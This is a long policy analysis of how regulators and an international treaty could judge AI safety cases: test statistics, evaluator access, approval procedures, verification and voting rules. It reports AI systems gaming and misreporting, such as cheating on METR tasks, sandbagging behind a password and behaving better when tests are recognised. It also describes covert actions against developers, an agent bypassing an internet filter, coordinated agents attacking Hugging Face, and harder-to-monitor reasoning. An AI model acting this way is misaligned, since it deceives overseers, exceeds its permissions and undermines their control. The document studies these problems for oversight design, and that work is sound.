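The third and fourth sub-claims in the example depend on how often something goes wrong, so a reviewer needs to know how low a failure rate the tests can support. Let q be the chance that a model fails in any one trial. If the trials are independent, the chance of n trials in a row without a failure is (1 − q)^n. Statisticians take as the 95 per cent upper bound the value of q at which this chance drops to 5 per cent, because a higher failure rate would very probably have produced at least one failure. The natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, so for small q the bound is

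q ≈ 3 / n.

A developer needs about 30,000 trials without a failure to support a claim that a model's failure rate is below 1 in 10,000. A single failure raises the requirement to about 47,000 trials. Even at a rate of 1 in 10,000, a service that handles a million tasks a day could fail 100 times a day.

Running that many trials is feasible even when each one is long. If each trial takes ten hours, 1,000 copies of the model working in parallel can finish 30,000 trials in 12.5 days. Someone then has to read the transcripts and judge whether the model misbehaved. At ten minutes each, that would take about 5,000 hours, or nearly three years of one person's work. Developers can delegate the reading to other AI models, but the reviewer then needs evidence that those models detect failures.

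It is also hard to make the trials independent. Testers often write a few hundred scenarios and vary the details. If 30,000 trials are 100 slight variations on each of 300 scenarios, and the model reacts the same way to every variation of a scenario, the developer has in effect run 300 trials, and the bound is 1 in 100.

### Tests that do not resemble real use

The formula also assumes that the model behaves in tests as it does elsewhere. In 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, a group that tests models for deception, studied how often models take covert actions against their developers' wishes. They trained versions of two OpenAI models, o3 and o4-mini, to read and reason about rules against such behaviour before acting, then measured covert actions across a wide range of artificial situations. OpenAI reported that the rate fell from 13 per cent to 0.4 per cent for o3, and from 8.7 per cent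 to 0.3 per cent for o4-mini.

A rate of 0.4 per cent is still 40 times as high as 1 in 10,000, but it comes from stress tests and does not show how often o3 would misbehave in ordinary work. More seriously, the improvement may be partly an illusion. Apollo Research's *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025) acknowledges that models are increasingly able to recognise such situations as tests of their alignment.

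Apollo's Marius Hobbhahn later presented evidence, in *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* (2025), that recognising a test affects a model's behaviour. He reported that test awareness rose from between 1 and 2 per cent in Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.7 to 20.6 per cent in an experimental model trained with reinforcement learning. A model took more covert harmful actions when researchers suppressed its awareness of being tested, and fewer when they increased it. So at least some of the good behaviour in tests depends on the model knowing that it is being tested, although nobody has established how much of the improvement in o3 this explains.

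Suppose a model recognises a fraction r of its tests and always behaves well in those. Only the other n(1 − r) trials are then informative, and the bound rises to 3 / (n(1 − r)). With r at 20.6 per cent, 30,000 clean trials still give an upper bound of about 1.3 in 10,000. With r at 99 per cent, the bound is 1 in 100. Moderate recognition would therefore raise the bound only slightly if the recognised tests were a random sample. They probably are not, because a scenario that offers a model the chance to do something terrible tends to look artificial, so the model may recognise the tests that matter most. Researchers will also underestimate r if they count only the cases in which a model mentions the test in its reasoning.

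Tests can also miss failures that nobody thought to test for. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that, during limited internal use of a model trained for very long tasks, the company saw failures that its existing tests had not captured. It paused access, turned the failures into new tests, added monitoring and then restored limited access. Supporters of gradual release can fairly cite this as a success, because a small group of users found the problem first. But the evidence came from letting people use the model, which is the step a licensing body would have to approve.

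Incident reports do not fill this gap. OpenAI published six in September and warned that they describe individual cases and do not show how often its models misbehave, according to The Business Times' *OpenAI to regularly disclose AI misbehaviour, warns safety challenges remain*. To calculate a rate, a reviewer would need to know how many tasks the models carried out and what share of incidents anyone noticed. OpenAI had acknowledged some earlier incidents only after third parties made them public.

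### Three readings of one model

Measuring a model's capability has run into trouble similar to that of measuring its trustworthiness. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, estimates a model's "time horizon", which is how long a person would need for a task that the model has a 50% chance of completing. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* reports that METR gave OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol more than 100 coding tasks, which take people from a few minutes to a day.

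The model cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested with the same setup. It exploited bugs in the test environment or used methods the task forbade. METR (2026) therefore calculated the time horizon in three ways.

| Treatment of cheating | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure, METR's usual method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard those attempts | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
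| Count it as success | More than 270 hours | Outside the range METR considers reliable |

If a treaty required special approval for models with a time horizon above 50 hours, GPT-5.6 Sol would not need approval under METR's usual method but would under either of the others. Each method has some merit. A model that cheats has not shown that it can do the task properly, but finding a flaw in a test environment also takes skill, which would be useful to an attacker.

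METR considered none of the three figures robust. It relied instead on the long-term trend and on other benchmark scores, and concluded that the model was not far ahead of its rivals and could not fully automate AI research. This judgement seems sensible, but OpenAI, the company under assessment, supplied those scores, and a deciding body would want to check them itself.

METR also found it reassuring that the model misbehaved so openly, because OpenAI's monitors had caught the incidents and would probably catch something worse. METR would be more worried if a later model misbehaved much less, because that model might have learned to avoid detection. OpenAI has since found that the reasoning of GPT-6 Astra, its flagship model, is harder to monitor. A lack of detected incidents can therefore mean that a model is safer or that its monitors miss more, and METR thinks an evaluator can tell the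 difference only with deep access to the developer's internal systems.

### What an outside evaluator needs to see

Access to a developer comes in degrees, and each adds evidence for a different part of the safety case.

| Access | What the evaluator can study | What remains hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Public interface | The model's behaviour with its safeguards on | What the model can do without them |
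| Internal model | Versions without safeguards, and the model's written reasoning | How the developer trained it |
| Training records | Checkpoints, training data, test results and alerts from monitors | Problems that nobody recorded |
| Staff and internal messages | What employees worry about, and whether the company follows its own rules | Anything the company still puts off limits |

For GPT-5.6 Sol, METR worked mainly at the second level. It received the finished model, a version without some of its safeguards, the model's raw reasoning, and OpenAI's answers to a questionnaire about risk. OpenAI's legal and communications staff had to approve METR's published account. METR understood that this review was only a check for confidential information, and it changed none of its conclusions. But OpenAI could legally have blocked any conclusion that depended on private information, so METR warned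 the public not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

Both leading American developers promised to go further. On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed having evaluators work inside AI companies, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged to match him.

On 15 October, Anthropic gave six METR employees company computers, office space and access to internal systems roughly equal to that of its own risk assessors, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*. They cannot see customer data, legally privileged material or the design of the models. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* explains that the company fears leaks about model design because the evaluators may also work for other developers. Anthropic cannot veto what METR publishes, but it can require redactions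 in narrow categories fixed in advance. METR can publicly dispute these redactions without revealing what they cover.

METR is so far the only evaluator with this much access. SecureBio, a nonprofit that is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report, still needs the company's approval to publish. Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado para auditar sus modelos* (2026) lists what Anthropic thinks an evaluator of frontier models needs: expertise, financial and operational independence, sufficient access and freedom to publish. The expertise includes being able to notice when a test has failed, for instance because the model is only pretending to be aligned. A treaty could use the same list, regardless of who pays and licenses the evaluators.

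OpenAI's arrangements are narrower and started with a pilot between 21 July and 11 August, in which METR and Redwood Research, another safety nonprofit, each sent one researcher to examine OpenAI's monitoring system. The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that the researchers found several vulnerabilities. OpenAI received 61 pages of findings, and the public received a broad summary. OpenAI told the evaluators that it had fixed the flaws affecting its live safeguards, but they had not verified this.

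On 16 November, OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations. METR will look for misaligned behaviour in the company's largest reinforcement learning run to date, and Transluce will examine the quality of its alignment tests. Goodfire will study the inner workings of models during training, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers. Apollo's task is closest to reviewing a safety case. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Zvi Mowshowitz quotes the four claims it will assess: that training did not encourage models to subvert their developers' controls, that strong tests do not provoke subversion, that models have not attempted it during internal use, and that monitors could detect the reasoning behind it. Apollo's team of six has four months, so its reports are unlikely before spring 2027.

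Critics say this does not fulfil Altman's pledge. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four seem able to talk to employees and that none can read the company's internal messages. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that Apollo may talk freely only with staff whom OpenAI has approved. Apollo must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with anyone else who approaches its team. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for embedded evaluations, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees and that it expects to deepen the relationships.

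The restriction on staff is a more serious weakness than the short list of models and records. An evaluator can ask for a document only if it suspects that the document exists, and employees are the most likely to mention it. Apollo also cannot publish what it learns from employees unless OpenAI confirms it or Apollo can establish it separately, though it may report that OpenAI refused to confirm something. Mowshowitz adds that none of the four projects checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety rules, although he welcomes all of them as a start.

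A treaty could ease the dispute over publication by letting an evaluator give the deciding body all the evidence and publish a redacted report. Trade secrets would then not prevent an informed decision, but the developer would have to trust the body's staff, some of whom might come from a rival country. If the body accepted redactions to reassure the developer, it would need a rule that a sub-claim counts as unproven when the body cannot see the evidence for it.

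Access is also of little use without enough time and people. After the Hugging Face break-in, two METR employees and Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher from another nonprofit, spent six days at OpenAI. There was so much material that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that Greenblatt wrote that the agents' output was often wrong, overconfident or missing key details.

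### Whether anyone can judge yet

MIRI goes much further than these critics, claiming that no regulator or standards body can yet judge whether a superintelligence is aligned, so more access or more trials would not help. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that nobody can read a model's aims from its weights, because developers grow it through training instead of designing each part. Testers have to infer those aims from behaviour, and a superintelligence with dangerous aims would have good reason to behave well until people could no longer stop it. Experience with weaker models might not carry over to a superintelligence, and people might not survive their first mistake with one.

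The evidence on test recognition gives this argument some support, since a model's behaviour in a test already depends partly on whether it detects the test. But no one has built a superintelligence, and the models that Apollo studied were far weaker, so the argument still relies heavily on extrapolation.

OpenAI thinks developers can judge present systems case by case. It introduced an alignment test that Astra had to pass before wider use inside the company, and it promises to slow or stop whenever the risk is unacceptable. METR's verdict on GPT-5.6 Sol is better evidence for this view because METR is outside the company. METR's measurements differed more than twentyfold, but it could still reach a limited conclusion about what the model was unable to do. But even OpenAI's head of alignment research, Kai Chen, does not think the industry has solved alignment and monitoring well enough to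 keep scaling responsibly at maximum speed, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI discloses new AI misalignment incidents*.

A deciding body could accept MIRI's claim about superintelligence and still judge present models individually. A developer that wants to release a model as a service can often argue that the model lacks the most dangerous capabilities, and can add monitoring in case that is wrong. A developer that wants to publish the weights can't rely on containment or monitoring, so it needs much stronger evidence that the model lacks those capabilities. If that evidence is sound, MIRI's claim has little bearing on either decision.

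The conflict is over large training runs, because nobody knows in advance how capable the resulting model will be. Someone who favours case-by-case judgement would let a run proceed in small steps, with tests at each checkpoint, and stop it when the developer could no longer show that the model lacked a dangerous capability. This works if capability grows gradually and the tests keep up. METR's experience with GPT-5.6 Sol gives some reason to doubt that the tests will keep up, and a sudden jump between checkpoints could leave the developer relying on containment it had tested only against weaker models. Someone who accepts MIRI's claim would therefore limit the size of runs and refuse to hear safety cases for any that might produce a superintelligence. They would also oppose a general-purpose exemption from the limit, or lifting a ban, until someone had found a way to judge alignment that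 does not depend on the model's good behaviour in tests.

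## The approval procedure, step by step

A body can act on a safety case only if it receives the case before the developer takes the step it covers. A procedure must therefore specify when the developer must apply, what it must submit and what it may not do while it waits. *Certified Safe* and the MIRI draft both set out such a procedure in detail. This section compares them using a hypothetical developer that wants to train a general model with strong coding skills, use it in-house and then sell access to it.

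Under *Certified Safe*, this developer applies for the 100-day run from the earlier example, which uses 100,000 chips and about 3.5 × 10^26 FLOP. The MIRI draft would ban that run, so under that draft the developer applies for a run about 700 times smaller, at 5 × 10^23 FLOP. A thousand H100 chips could finish the smaller run in about 15 days.

### How regulators certify an aircraft

*Certified Safe* borrows its procedure from the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which must approve the design of every new airliner. The manufacturer and the FAA first agree on a certification basis, a list of the requirements the aircraft must meet. Most come from published regulations, which contain thousands of conditions. A twin-engine airliner, for example, must be able to climb at a gradient of at least 1.2 per cent once it is 400 feet above the runway, and its emergency lights must work for at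 least 10 minutes after an emergency landing. If a design has unusual features, the FAA adds special conditions. It added 32 for the Airbus A380, including one on the stairways between its decks.

The manufacturer then plans how to show that the aircraft meets each item on the list. The FAA reviews the plan, observes some of the tests and has its own pilots repeat some of the flight tests. It approves the design when the results satisfy every item. The manufacturer must then follow further instructions to keep the aircraft safe in service. The two sides agree on the list before testing, so the manufacturer cannot choose whichever standard its aircraft meets.

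The method depends on knowing what belongs on the list, which regulators learned from decades of accidents and near misses. Nobody has a comparable list for AI. *Certified Safe* describes this as perhaps the most serious obstacle to its proposal, because a model could satisfy every item and still cause harm in a way nobody foresaw, or through several small failures at once.

### One run through five phases

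*Certified Safe* assigns the decisions to an imagined US agency, but the staff of an international body could do the same work. The procedure has five phases, with a gate at the end of each of the first four.

In the first phase, ideation, the developer consults the agency informally, soon after releasing its previous model. They discuss which of the new model's planned abilities the developer could later show to be safe, and start negotiating a timetable. The developer then reports how much computation it intends to use. Most projects leave the process at this point because they are too small.

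The imaginary training run is large enough for the procedure to continue, so the agency appoints a board of independent researchers and its own senior inspectors. Before training, the developer must submit an application in five parts. The first describes the model's design, its training data and the setting in which people will use it. The second states how many FLOP each stage of training will take. The third forecasts the model's test scores at a series of checkpoints, with a margin of error for each. The fourth lists the safety measures for the training period, which must be strong enough for a somewhat more capable model than the developer expects. The fifth shows that the developer's data centres can resist the kind of thief likely to target such a model.

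The board examines the forecasts most closely, because they determine how strict the other measures must be. A developer that forecasts too high pays for security it does not need, and forecasting too low risks a halt mid-run. The board can demand any relevant information and bring in outside experts. Once it is satisfied, the agency issues a training authorization. Training at this scale without one is illegal, so a developer that has no answer by its planned start date has to wait.

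Suppose a developer forecast that its model would complete 40 to 50 per cent of a set of hacking tasks a third of the way through training, but the model completes 65 per cent. The developer must revise its later forecasts and, if they rise far enough, strengthen its security. The board can halt the run if it would probably not have been authorized on the basis of the new forecasts. It can also halt the run if, for instance, the model already matches the best in the world with two-thirds of its training left.

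While the model trains, the agency writes its certification basis and the developer plans a test for each item in it. Doing this during training saves time and lets the agency use what it learns from the checkpoints. If a checkpoint is good at navigating the internet, for example, the agency can add a special condition, such as requiring the model to obey websites' instructions about which pages automated visitors may open.

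In the fourth phase, the developer runs the tests on the finished model and submits results as they arrive. The agency has full access to the model and repeats a sample of the tests. It may keep the sample secret so that the developer has to take equal care over every test. If the model fails a test, the developer can offer more evidence, retrain the model or ask for permission to use it in a more limited setting. Retraining takes the most work because the developer then has to repeat many of the earlier tests.

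If the model passes, the agency issues a card that lists the permitted uses and their safeguards. Every other use is illegal. Use inside the company also counts as deployment, although the requirements may differ from those for a public chatbot.

The certificate has no expiry date. In the last phase, the developer and the agency keep testing the model with the newest techniques for drawing out hidden abilities. The developer also reports incidents and near misses, and the agency can suspend or revoke the certificate after an inspection.

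### Two signatures at the data centre

Under Article IV of the treaty drafted by Scher and colleagues, the main decision comes before training. The developer's government, not the developer, files the report. For the smaller hypothetical run, the government gives the technical body all the training code, all the training data and an estimate of the FLOP. The body's staff examine this material at the training site or through a secure channel, under supervision and with a log of what they open. They can refuse the run solely because they did not get enough access.

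An American and a Chinese inspector must then both approve the run in writing, at the data centre, before it can start. Either can withhold approval or require changes. They check that the code uses only methods on the technical body's approved list, and they may not take away data or storage devices. The article sets no deadline for their approval.

During the run, the technical body can ask for any checkpoint, including the finished model. It agrees in advance to small changes that the developer must report but can make without further approval. If monitoring reveals worrying abilities or behaviour, the body can order a pause for as long as it thinks necessary. The order can cover a whole class of runs, so an alarming result in one country could stop similar projects everywhere. A government that discovers an undeclared run must report and halt it, and only the technical body can allow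 the run to resume.

Article IV does not require approval for release, so once training is over, the developer could sell access to the model or publish its weights. This is consistent with the draft's deliberately low limits on training. But if a supervised model turned out much worse than expected, the article would let the technical body pause similar runs but would not clearly let it stop the release.

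MIRI's earlier draft, the one with a universal agency, treats the same application quite differently.

| Question | Earlier draft | November 2025 draft |
|---|---|---|
| Who approves the run? | The agency's staff | American and Chinese inspectors; the technical body can also refuse |
| What if nobody replies for 30 days? | The run is approved, unless the agency gives notice that it needs longer | The run cannot start |
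| Which methods may the developer use? | No approved list | Only those on the approved list |
| Who learns about the run? | The agency, unless the run breaks the treaty | The technical body and the US and Chinese governments |
| Who grants exemptions? | The technical staff, after a two-thirds vote of the council | The technical body, subject to a veto |

The later draft relies much less on a neutral agency and much more on two governments watching each other. A third country may find this hard to accept, because both governments would receive information about its developers' runs.

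MIRI's May 2026 summary keeps the two on-site approvals and the power to pause. It does not mention the approved list of methods or the small changes agreed in advance. These omissions may not mean the policy changed, because the summary condenses more than fifty pages into a few.

### Whether the run is the one approved

An inspector who has approved a plan still has to find out whether the developer followed it. The developer might use more computation than it declared, train on different data, or submit a different model for testing.

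*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes a method in which a data centre records what its chips do, and inspectors confirm enough of the record to show that too little unverified chip time remains for a forbidden run. At 40 per cent of full speed, an H100 performs about 3.4 × 10^19 operations a day. A site with 100,000 of them has 3 million chip-days in a 30-day month, and a run at the MIRI draft's ban threshold of 10^24 FLOP needs only about 29,000. To rule one out, inspectors would have to account for more than 99 per cent of the site's chip time.

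To check the code and data, inspectors can repeat part of the training. They choose a stretch between two saved checkpoints, start from the first, apply the declared code and data, and see whether they arrive at the second. They must allow for small differences, because chips do not always add numbers in the same order. If a run has 1,000 stretches and the developer departed from the plan in 50 of them, repeating 60 at random would expose at least one departure about 95 per cent of the time, using 6 per cent of the original computation. If the developer had put harmful data in only one stretch, the same check would catch it just 6 per cent of the time.

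The inspectors also need somewhere to do this. If they use the developer's machines, the developer might tamper with the result, and if they use their own, the code might leak. Scher and Thiergart suggest a data centre that both sides trust, but call this "a tall order".

Matching the tested model to the trained one is easier in principle. Inspectors can compute a short fingerprint of the weights when training ends and compare it with the fingerprint of the model they test. Any change to the weights would almost certainly change the fingerprint. Inspectors also need to know that the machines serving customers run the same model. For this, Scher and Thiergart pointed to trusted execution environments, which are protected areas of a chip. These could run only code that both sides had approved and could keep each side's secrets from the other. Scher and Thiergart expected simple versions to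 be available soon, but warned that existing chips might not withstand an attack by a well-resourced state.

*Certified Safe* describes secret substitution as one of the hardest enforcement problems. A company could use an approved model as cover for a different one, or copy a new model on the day training ends and use it internally. It could also train a model to seem less capable until someone enters a password, in which case the fingerprints would match but the test results would be misleading.

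In November 2024, Scher and Thiergart judged that the vast majority of the methods they reviewed needed years of research, but physical access can often replace advanced technology. Inspectors could count chips and install cameras immediately. With modest changes to existing equipment, they could also limit the data that passes between groups of chips, so that each group can answer customers' questions but the groups cannot efficiently train a large model together. Whistleblowers can also reveal violations that instruments miss. Volkswagen deceived regulators about its diesel emissions until August 2015, when an employee defied instructions and told the regulators that its cars used software to cheat the tests.

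On 24 November, the Safe AI Forum published *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), a paper by Chinese and Western researchers. It examines how governments can turn broad goals into concrete claims that someone can check. For example, they could replace a promise to train responsibly, which an inspector cannot check, with a claim that 1,000 named chips performed no more than 5 × 10^23 operations for a particular run.

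Shih and colleagues discuss three kinds of verification, based on oversight, proof and infrastructure, which they regard as complementary. In the imaginary run, the visiting inspectors would provide oversight. A cryptographic record might prove how much computation the run used without revealing the code, and monitoring devices could form part of the data centre's infrastructure. A government that distrusted the inspectors could still rely on the record or the devices. The researchers also consider how the two countries could develop verification tools that both trust. This matters because neither is likely to accept equipment that the other designed alone. Some of these mechanisms are more mature than others, and the researchers expect that practical arrangements will require more testing and more work with public authorities and industry.

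Negotiators may be tempted to leave out whatever is hardest to inspect. War on the Rocks draws this lesson from the 1963 nuclear test ban talks. Negotiators failed to agree on a comprehensive ban, and the resulting treaty left out underground tests, the category that required intrusive inspection. Negotiators of an AI treaty could make the same compromise by requiring data centres to hand over their logs but denying inspectors access to the code. Inspectors would then know how large a run was but very little about what it was producing.

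### Where the gates belong

Two OpenAI incidents in 2026 show what each gate might have caught. In the first, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July, according to the company's technical report, published in August. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, and OpenAI discovered on 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible. METR's investigation found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged messages on an unauthorised board, and that about 700 had joined the attack.

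The agents were taking a test of their hacking skills, the kind of test a regulator would demand. Under *Certified Safe*, the board would already have approved the test plan and could have refused one with weak containment. But OpenAI believed its agents were isolated, and a board that only read the plan might have believed so too. To check, the board would have needed to hire people to attack the test environment before the test began. Under Article IV, a finished model would already have passed its only checkpoint.

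The second incident happened during training on 20 September, when an agent bypassed a filter restricting its internet access and put a question to an outside chatbot. The Press Trust of India reported it in *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). OpenAI stopped the run. A board could have examined the filter before training began, but it might easily have missed the same flaw, so in this case the power to pause matters more than the initial approval. Article IV covers such an escape, which is plainly worrying behaviour. The forced pauses that *Certified Safe* describes respond to unexpectedly high capability, so its authorization would also need to require that the run stop after any escape.

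In September, OpenAI stopped the run itself, so an outside body's power to stop it would have mattered mainly in deciding when the run could resume. In July, OpenAI didn't connect the attack to its own agents until a week after the attack ended. An inspector who relied on OpenAI's alerts would have found out no sooner, so a power to pause is of limited use unless the inspector can also see the raw records and has the staff or software to read them.

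Both incidents suggest adding a check before a model first gets tools or a network connection that it could misuse, whether in training or in a test. Developers may run thousands of tests, too many for the body to approve separately. It could instead certify the environment, much as *Certified Safe* proposes certifying data centres in advance for models up to a given security level. Those levels measure how well a site resists theft, so an environment's certificate would also have to state how capable a model it can contain. If a checkpoint exceeded that limit, the developer would have to move it to an environment certified for more capable models before testing it further.

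### What earlier gates cost

Delay is the most obvious drawback. If the developer rents its 100,000 chips for $2 an hour each, a 30-day wait costs $144 million. It could use the chips for other work in the meantime, which would reduce the loss, but a competitor might also catch up. *Certified Safe* notes that no lead in frontier AI lasts longer than a year, while the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) took a median of 11 months to review a new drug in 2022, down from 32.5 months in 1980. For the smaller run under Article IV, a 30-day wait would be twice as long as the training.

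A deadline can limit delay, but the treaty then has to specify what happens when the deadline passes. Under a 1938 US law, a company could sell a new drug unless the FDA blocked it within 60 days. In 1960 and 1961, FDA medical officer Frances Kelsey kept thalidomide off the US market by repeatedly asking the manufacturer for more evidence, which restarted the 60-day period. The drug caused severe birth defects in other countries. In 1962, Congress extended the period to 180 days and required the FDA to explicitly approve a drug before it could be sold.

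MIRI's earlier draft resembles the 1938 law because a run is approved if the agency doesn't respond within 30 days, but the agency can extend that deadline as often as it likes. A determined official could keep extending it, as Kelsey did, while an overworked one could approve a dangerous run by forgetting about it. The November 2025 draft has the opposite weakness, because an inspector can block a harmless run by not answering.

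The rule for missed deadlines could instead depend on whether the body can undo a mistake. If the body doesn't answer in time, a small training run with familiar methods might count as approved, since the body could still pause it, while a request to publish weights might count as refused, since nobody can reverse publication. For cases in between, a more senior official could then have to answer and give reasons.

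Earlier gates also expose more secrets. Testers can judge a finished model from its behaviour, but approving a training run under Article IV means showing code and data to officials of a rival power. The data may include health records, bank details and trade secrets. Access logs and the rule against removing storage devices protect files, but an inspector can still remember a training technique that takes one sentence to explain. *Certified Safe* points out that aircraft designs are rarely stolen despite FAA review. This is only partly reassuring, because an aircraft design is too complex to copy from memory.

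The approved list of methods should reduce this exposure, because a supervised run may use only methods the technical body already knows. But a developer that invents a better method, including one that makes models safer, would have to disclose it and wait for the body to add it to the list.

The procedure also needs specialist staff. The FAA's certification service employs more than 1,400 engineers, inspectors, test pilots and other specialists, but only about 5 per cent of Americans with doctorates in AI work in government. *Certified Safe* expects few applications at a time because its threshold is so high. Article IV covers much smaller runs, so it would produce many more applications. If there were 1,000 runs a year of 15 days each, and one inspector from each country stayed throughout, the inspectors would spend a total of 30,000 days on site. That is full-time work for about 140 people,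 not counting those who read the code beforehand. Fees could pay for some of this work. In 2024, the FDA planned to collect $2.4 billion of its $4.6 billion budget for medical product safety from the companies it regulates. *Certified Safe* suggests similar fees for AI, part of which could subsidise smaller developers.

The body could save the most time by not examining the same thing twice. It could publish standard tests for common requirements, as the FAA does, and look less closely at developers with a good record. The MIRI draft would also let the technical body presume approval for certain uses, such as medical tools. Standing approval suits things that change slowly, such as the security of a building. It is riskier for a training method, because a method that is already well known can produce new abilities in a larger run. To reduce this risk, the body could set a maximum run size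 and capability level for each approval.

Developers also change their models after approval. *Certified Safe* allows a developer that discovers a new threat to retrain a released model against it while the service stays online, as long as the developer notifies the agency and repeats some of the tests. A treaty would need to define which other changes require a new application. Using more computation than was approved, using a method not on the list, or giving the model a new tool would fairly clearly require one.

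The body could require a new decision when a change affects anything that the safety case relied on. The size of the change is a poor guide, because abliteration alters a model only slightly but still removes its refusals. If the safety case relied on refusals, even a tiny edit that weakened them would need a new decision, but a large update to the model's knowledge of French tax law might need only a report.

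## Votes, vetoes and disputes

Two competent inspectors can read the same safety case and disagree about whether to approve it. An agreement therefore has to specify how many of the people judging an application must approve it, who can overrule them, and what happens to the model until the dispute is settled.

### How the voting rule changes the mistakes

Suppose each judge approves one in five unsafe models and refuses one in five safe ones. Suppose also that the judges err independently, so a mistake by one doesn't make a mistake by another more likely.

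Suppose each judge is wrong 20 per cent of the time, independently of the others. If two judges must both approve, the body approves an unsafe model only when both are wrong, which happens 0.2 × 0.2 = 4 per cent of the time. It approves a safe model only when both are right, or 0.8 × 0.8 = 64 per cent of the time, and refuses the other 36 per cent. If either judge can approve alone, the body approves 36 per cent of unsafe models and refuses 4 per cent of safe ones. If a majority of three decides, the body errs when exactly two judges are wrong (9.6 per cent) or all three are (0.8 per cent), so it approves 10.4 per cent of unsafe models and refuses 10.4 per cent of safe ones.

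The best rule depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does. In the earlier example, refusing a safe model loses 1 and approving an unsafe one loses 1,000. The table shows the expected loss in that example for three values of p, the probability, before anyone votes, that the model is unsafe.

| p | Refuse without a vote | Either of two can approve | Majority of three | Both of two must approve |
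|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2% | 1.00 | 0.76 | 0.31 | 0.44 |
| 1% | 0.99 | 3.64 | 1.14 | 0.76 |
| 2% | 0.98 | 7.24 | 2.18 | 1.15 |

When p is 2 per cent, the body does best to refuse without consulting the judges. These judges are four times as likely to approve a safe model as an unsafe one, so each approval cuts the odds that the model is unsafe to a quarter. Two approvals cut the odds to a sixteenth, which lowers p from 2 per cent to about 0.13 per cent, still above the 0.1 per cent limit that these costs imply. Requiring a third approval would bring a starting p of up to about 6 per cent within the limit, but the body would then refuse almost half of all safe models.

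A veto for each member is much more workable in a council of two than in a council of 15, where unanimity becomes impractical. If 15 such judges all had to agree, they would approve only 3.5 per cent of safe models. If approval needed only ten of the 15 votes, they would approve about one unsafe model in 9,000 and refuse only 6 per cent of safe ones.

### Shared tests and partisan votes

Those figures overstate the reliability of committees, because the judges would probably all read the same test results. If the model recognised the tests and behaved well, the results would mislead all the judges at once. Suppose the tests mislead every judge in 10 per cent of cases, and in the rest each judge errs independently about 11 per cent of the time. Each judge is still wrong in 20 per cent of cases, but half of those errors are shared by all the judges.

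| Rule | False approvals and refusals, independent errors | The same, half of errors shared |
|---|---|---|
| One judge | 20% and 20% | 20% and 20% |
| Both of two must approve | 4% and 36% | 11% and 29% |
| Either of two can approve | 36% and 4% | 29% and 11% |
| Majority of three | 10.4% and 10.4% | 13% and 13% |
| Ten of 15 must approve | 0.01% and 6% | 10% and 10% |

False approvals cannot fall below 10 per cent however many judges vote, because nobody detects the unsafe models in those cases. If all the errors were shared, every rule in the table would perform like a single judge. A body that already has a few competent judges would therefore gain more from a second set of tests, designed by people who had not seen the first, than from more judges. The American and Chinese inspectors in the MIRI draft would read the same code and data, but each government also keeps its own intelligence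 effort, which could supply some independent evidence.

Inspectors may also be dishonest. Suppose two rival states each have an inspector who approves every run at home and refuses every run by the rival. Requiring both inspectors to approve a run would then block every run in both countries, while requiring only one approval would let every run start, including unsafe ones.

Majority voting is less vulnerable to partisans. On a panel of the two partisans and one honest judge, the partisans' votes cancel, so the honest judge decides and the panel errs 20 per cent of the time. With three honest judges beside the partisans, the error rate returns to 10.4 per cent, at least if the honest judges err independently. Excluding both partisans would produce the same results. But if a loyal ally of the developer's state replaces one of the three honest judges, approval by either of the other two is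 enough for a majority, and the rate of false approvals rises to 36 per cent.

If a judge habitually blocked a rival's runs, the pattern would eventually be visible in the record. An honest judge who wrongly refused 20 per cent of safe runs would refuse five or more out of ten only about 3 per cent of the time. However, nobody would know for certain that all ten were safe, and the judge could claim to have noticed dangers that others missed.

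One advantage of requiring both approvals is that the foreign inspector still stops most unsafe runs if the home inspector is corrupt. This protection matters most for decisions nobody can reverse, such as publishing weights. It seems a poor reason to let one hostile government block a modest medical model that inspectors could pause at any time.

### Article XI and the accused member

Article XI of the MIRI draft sets out what happens when one government suspects another of breaking the treaty. The accuser notifies the suspect, the Director-General and the council. The suspect must acknowledge the notice within 36 hours and provide an explanation within five days. Scher and colleagues adapted this from the Chemical Weapons Convention, which allows ten days, and think even five may be too slow for AI.

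A state can meet a deadline for replying without answering the question. In October 2021, 45 parties to the chemical weapons treaty used its version of the procedure to question Russia about the nerve-agent poisoning of the opposition politician Alexei Navalny. Russia replied on time, but mostly with questions of its own.

If the explanation doesn't settle the matter, the accuser can ask the council to rule. The council can have the technical body compile documents, hold closed technical sessions and recommend a solution. It can also approve a challenge inspection. The host state then has 24 hours to open the site, and in the meantime foreign officials may watch it and search people and vehicles leaving it. If the council finds a violation, it can require more monitoring, restrict the violator's AI activities or make it give up hardware. It can also call for sanctions or recommend the forceful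 measures in Article XII. Article XI sets no deadline for the ruling, although Scher and colleagues hope the process will be fast enough that governments will wait for it before acting alone.

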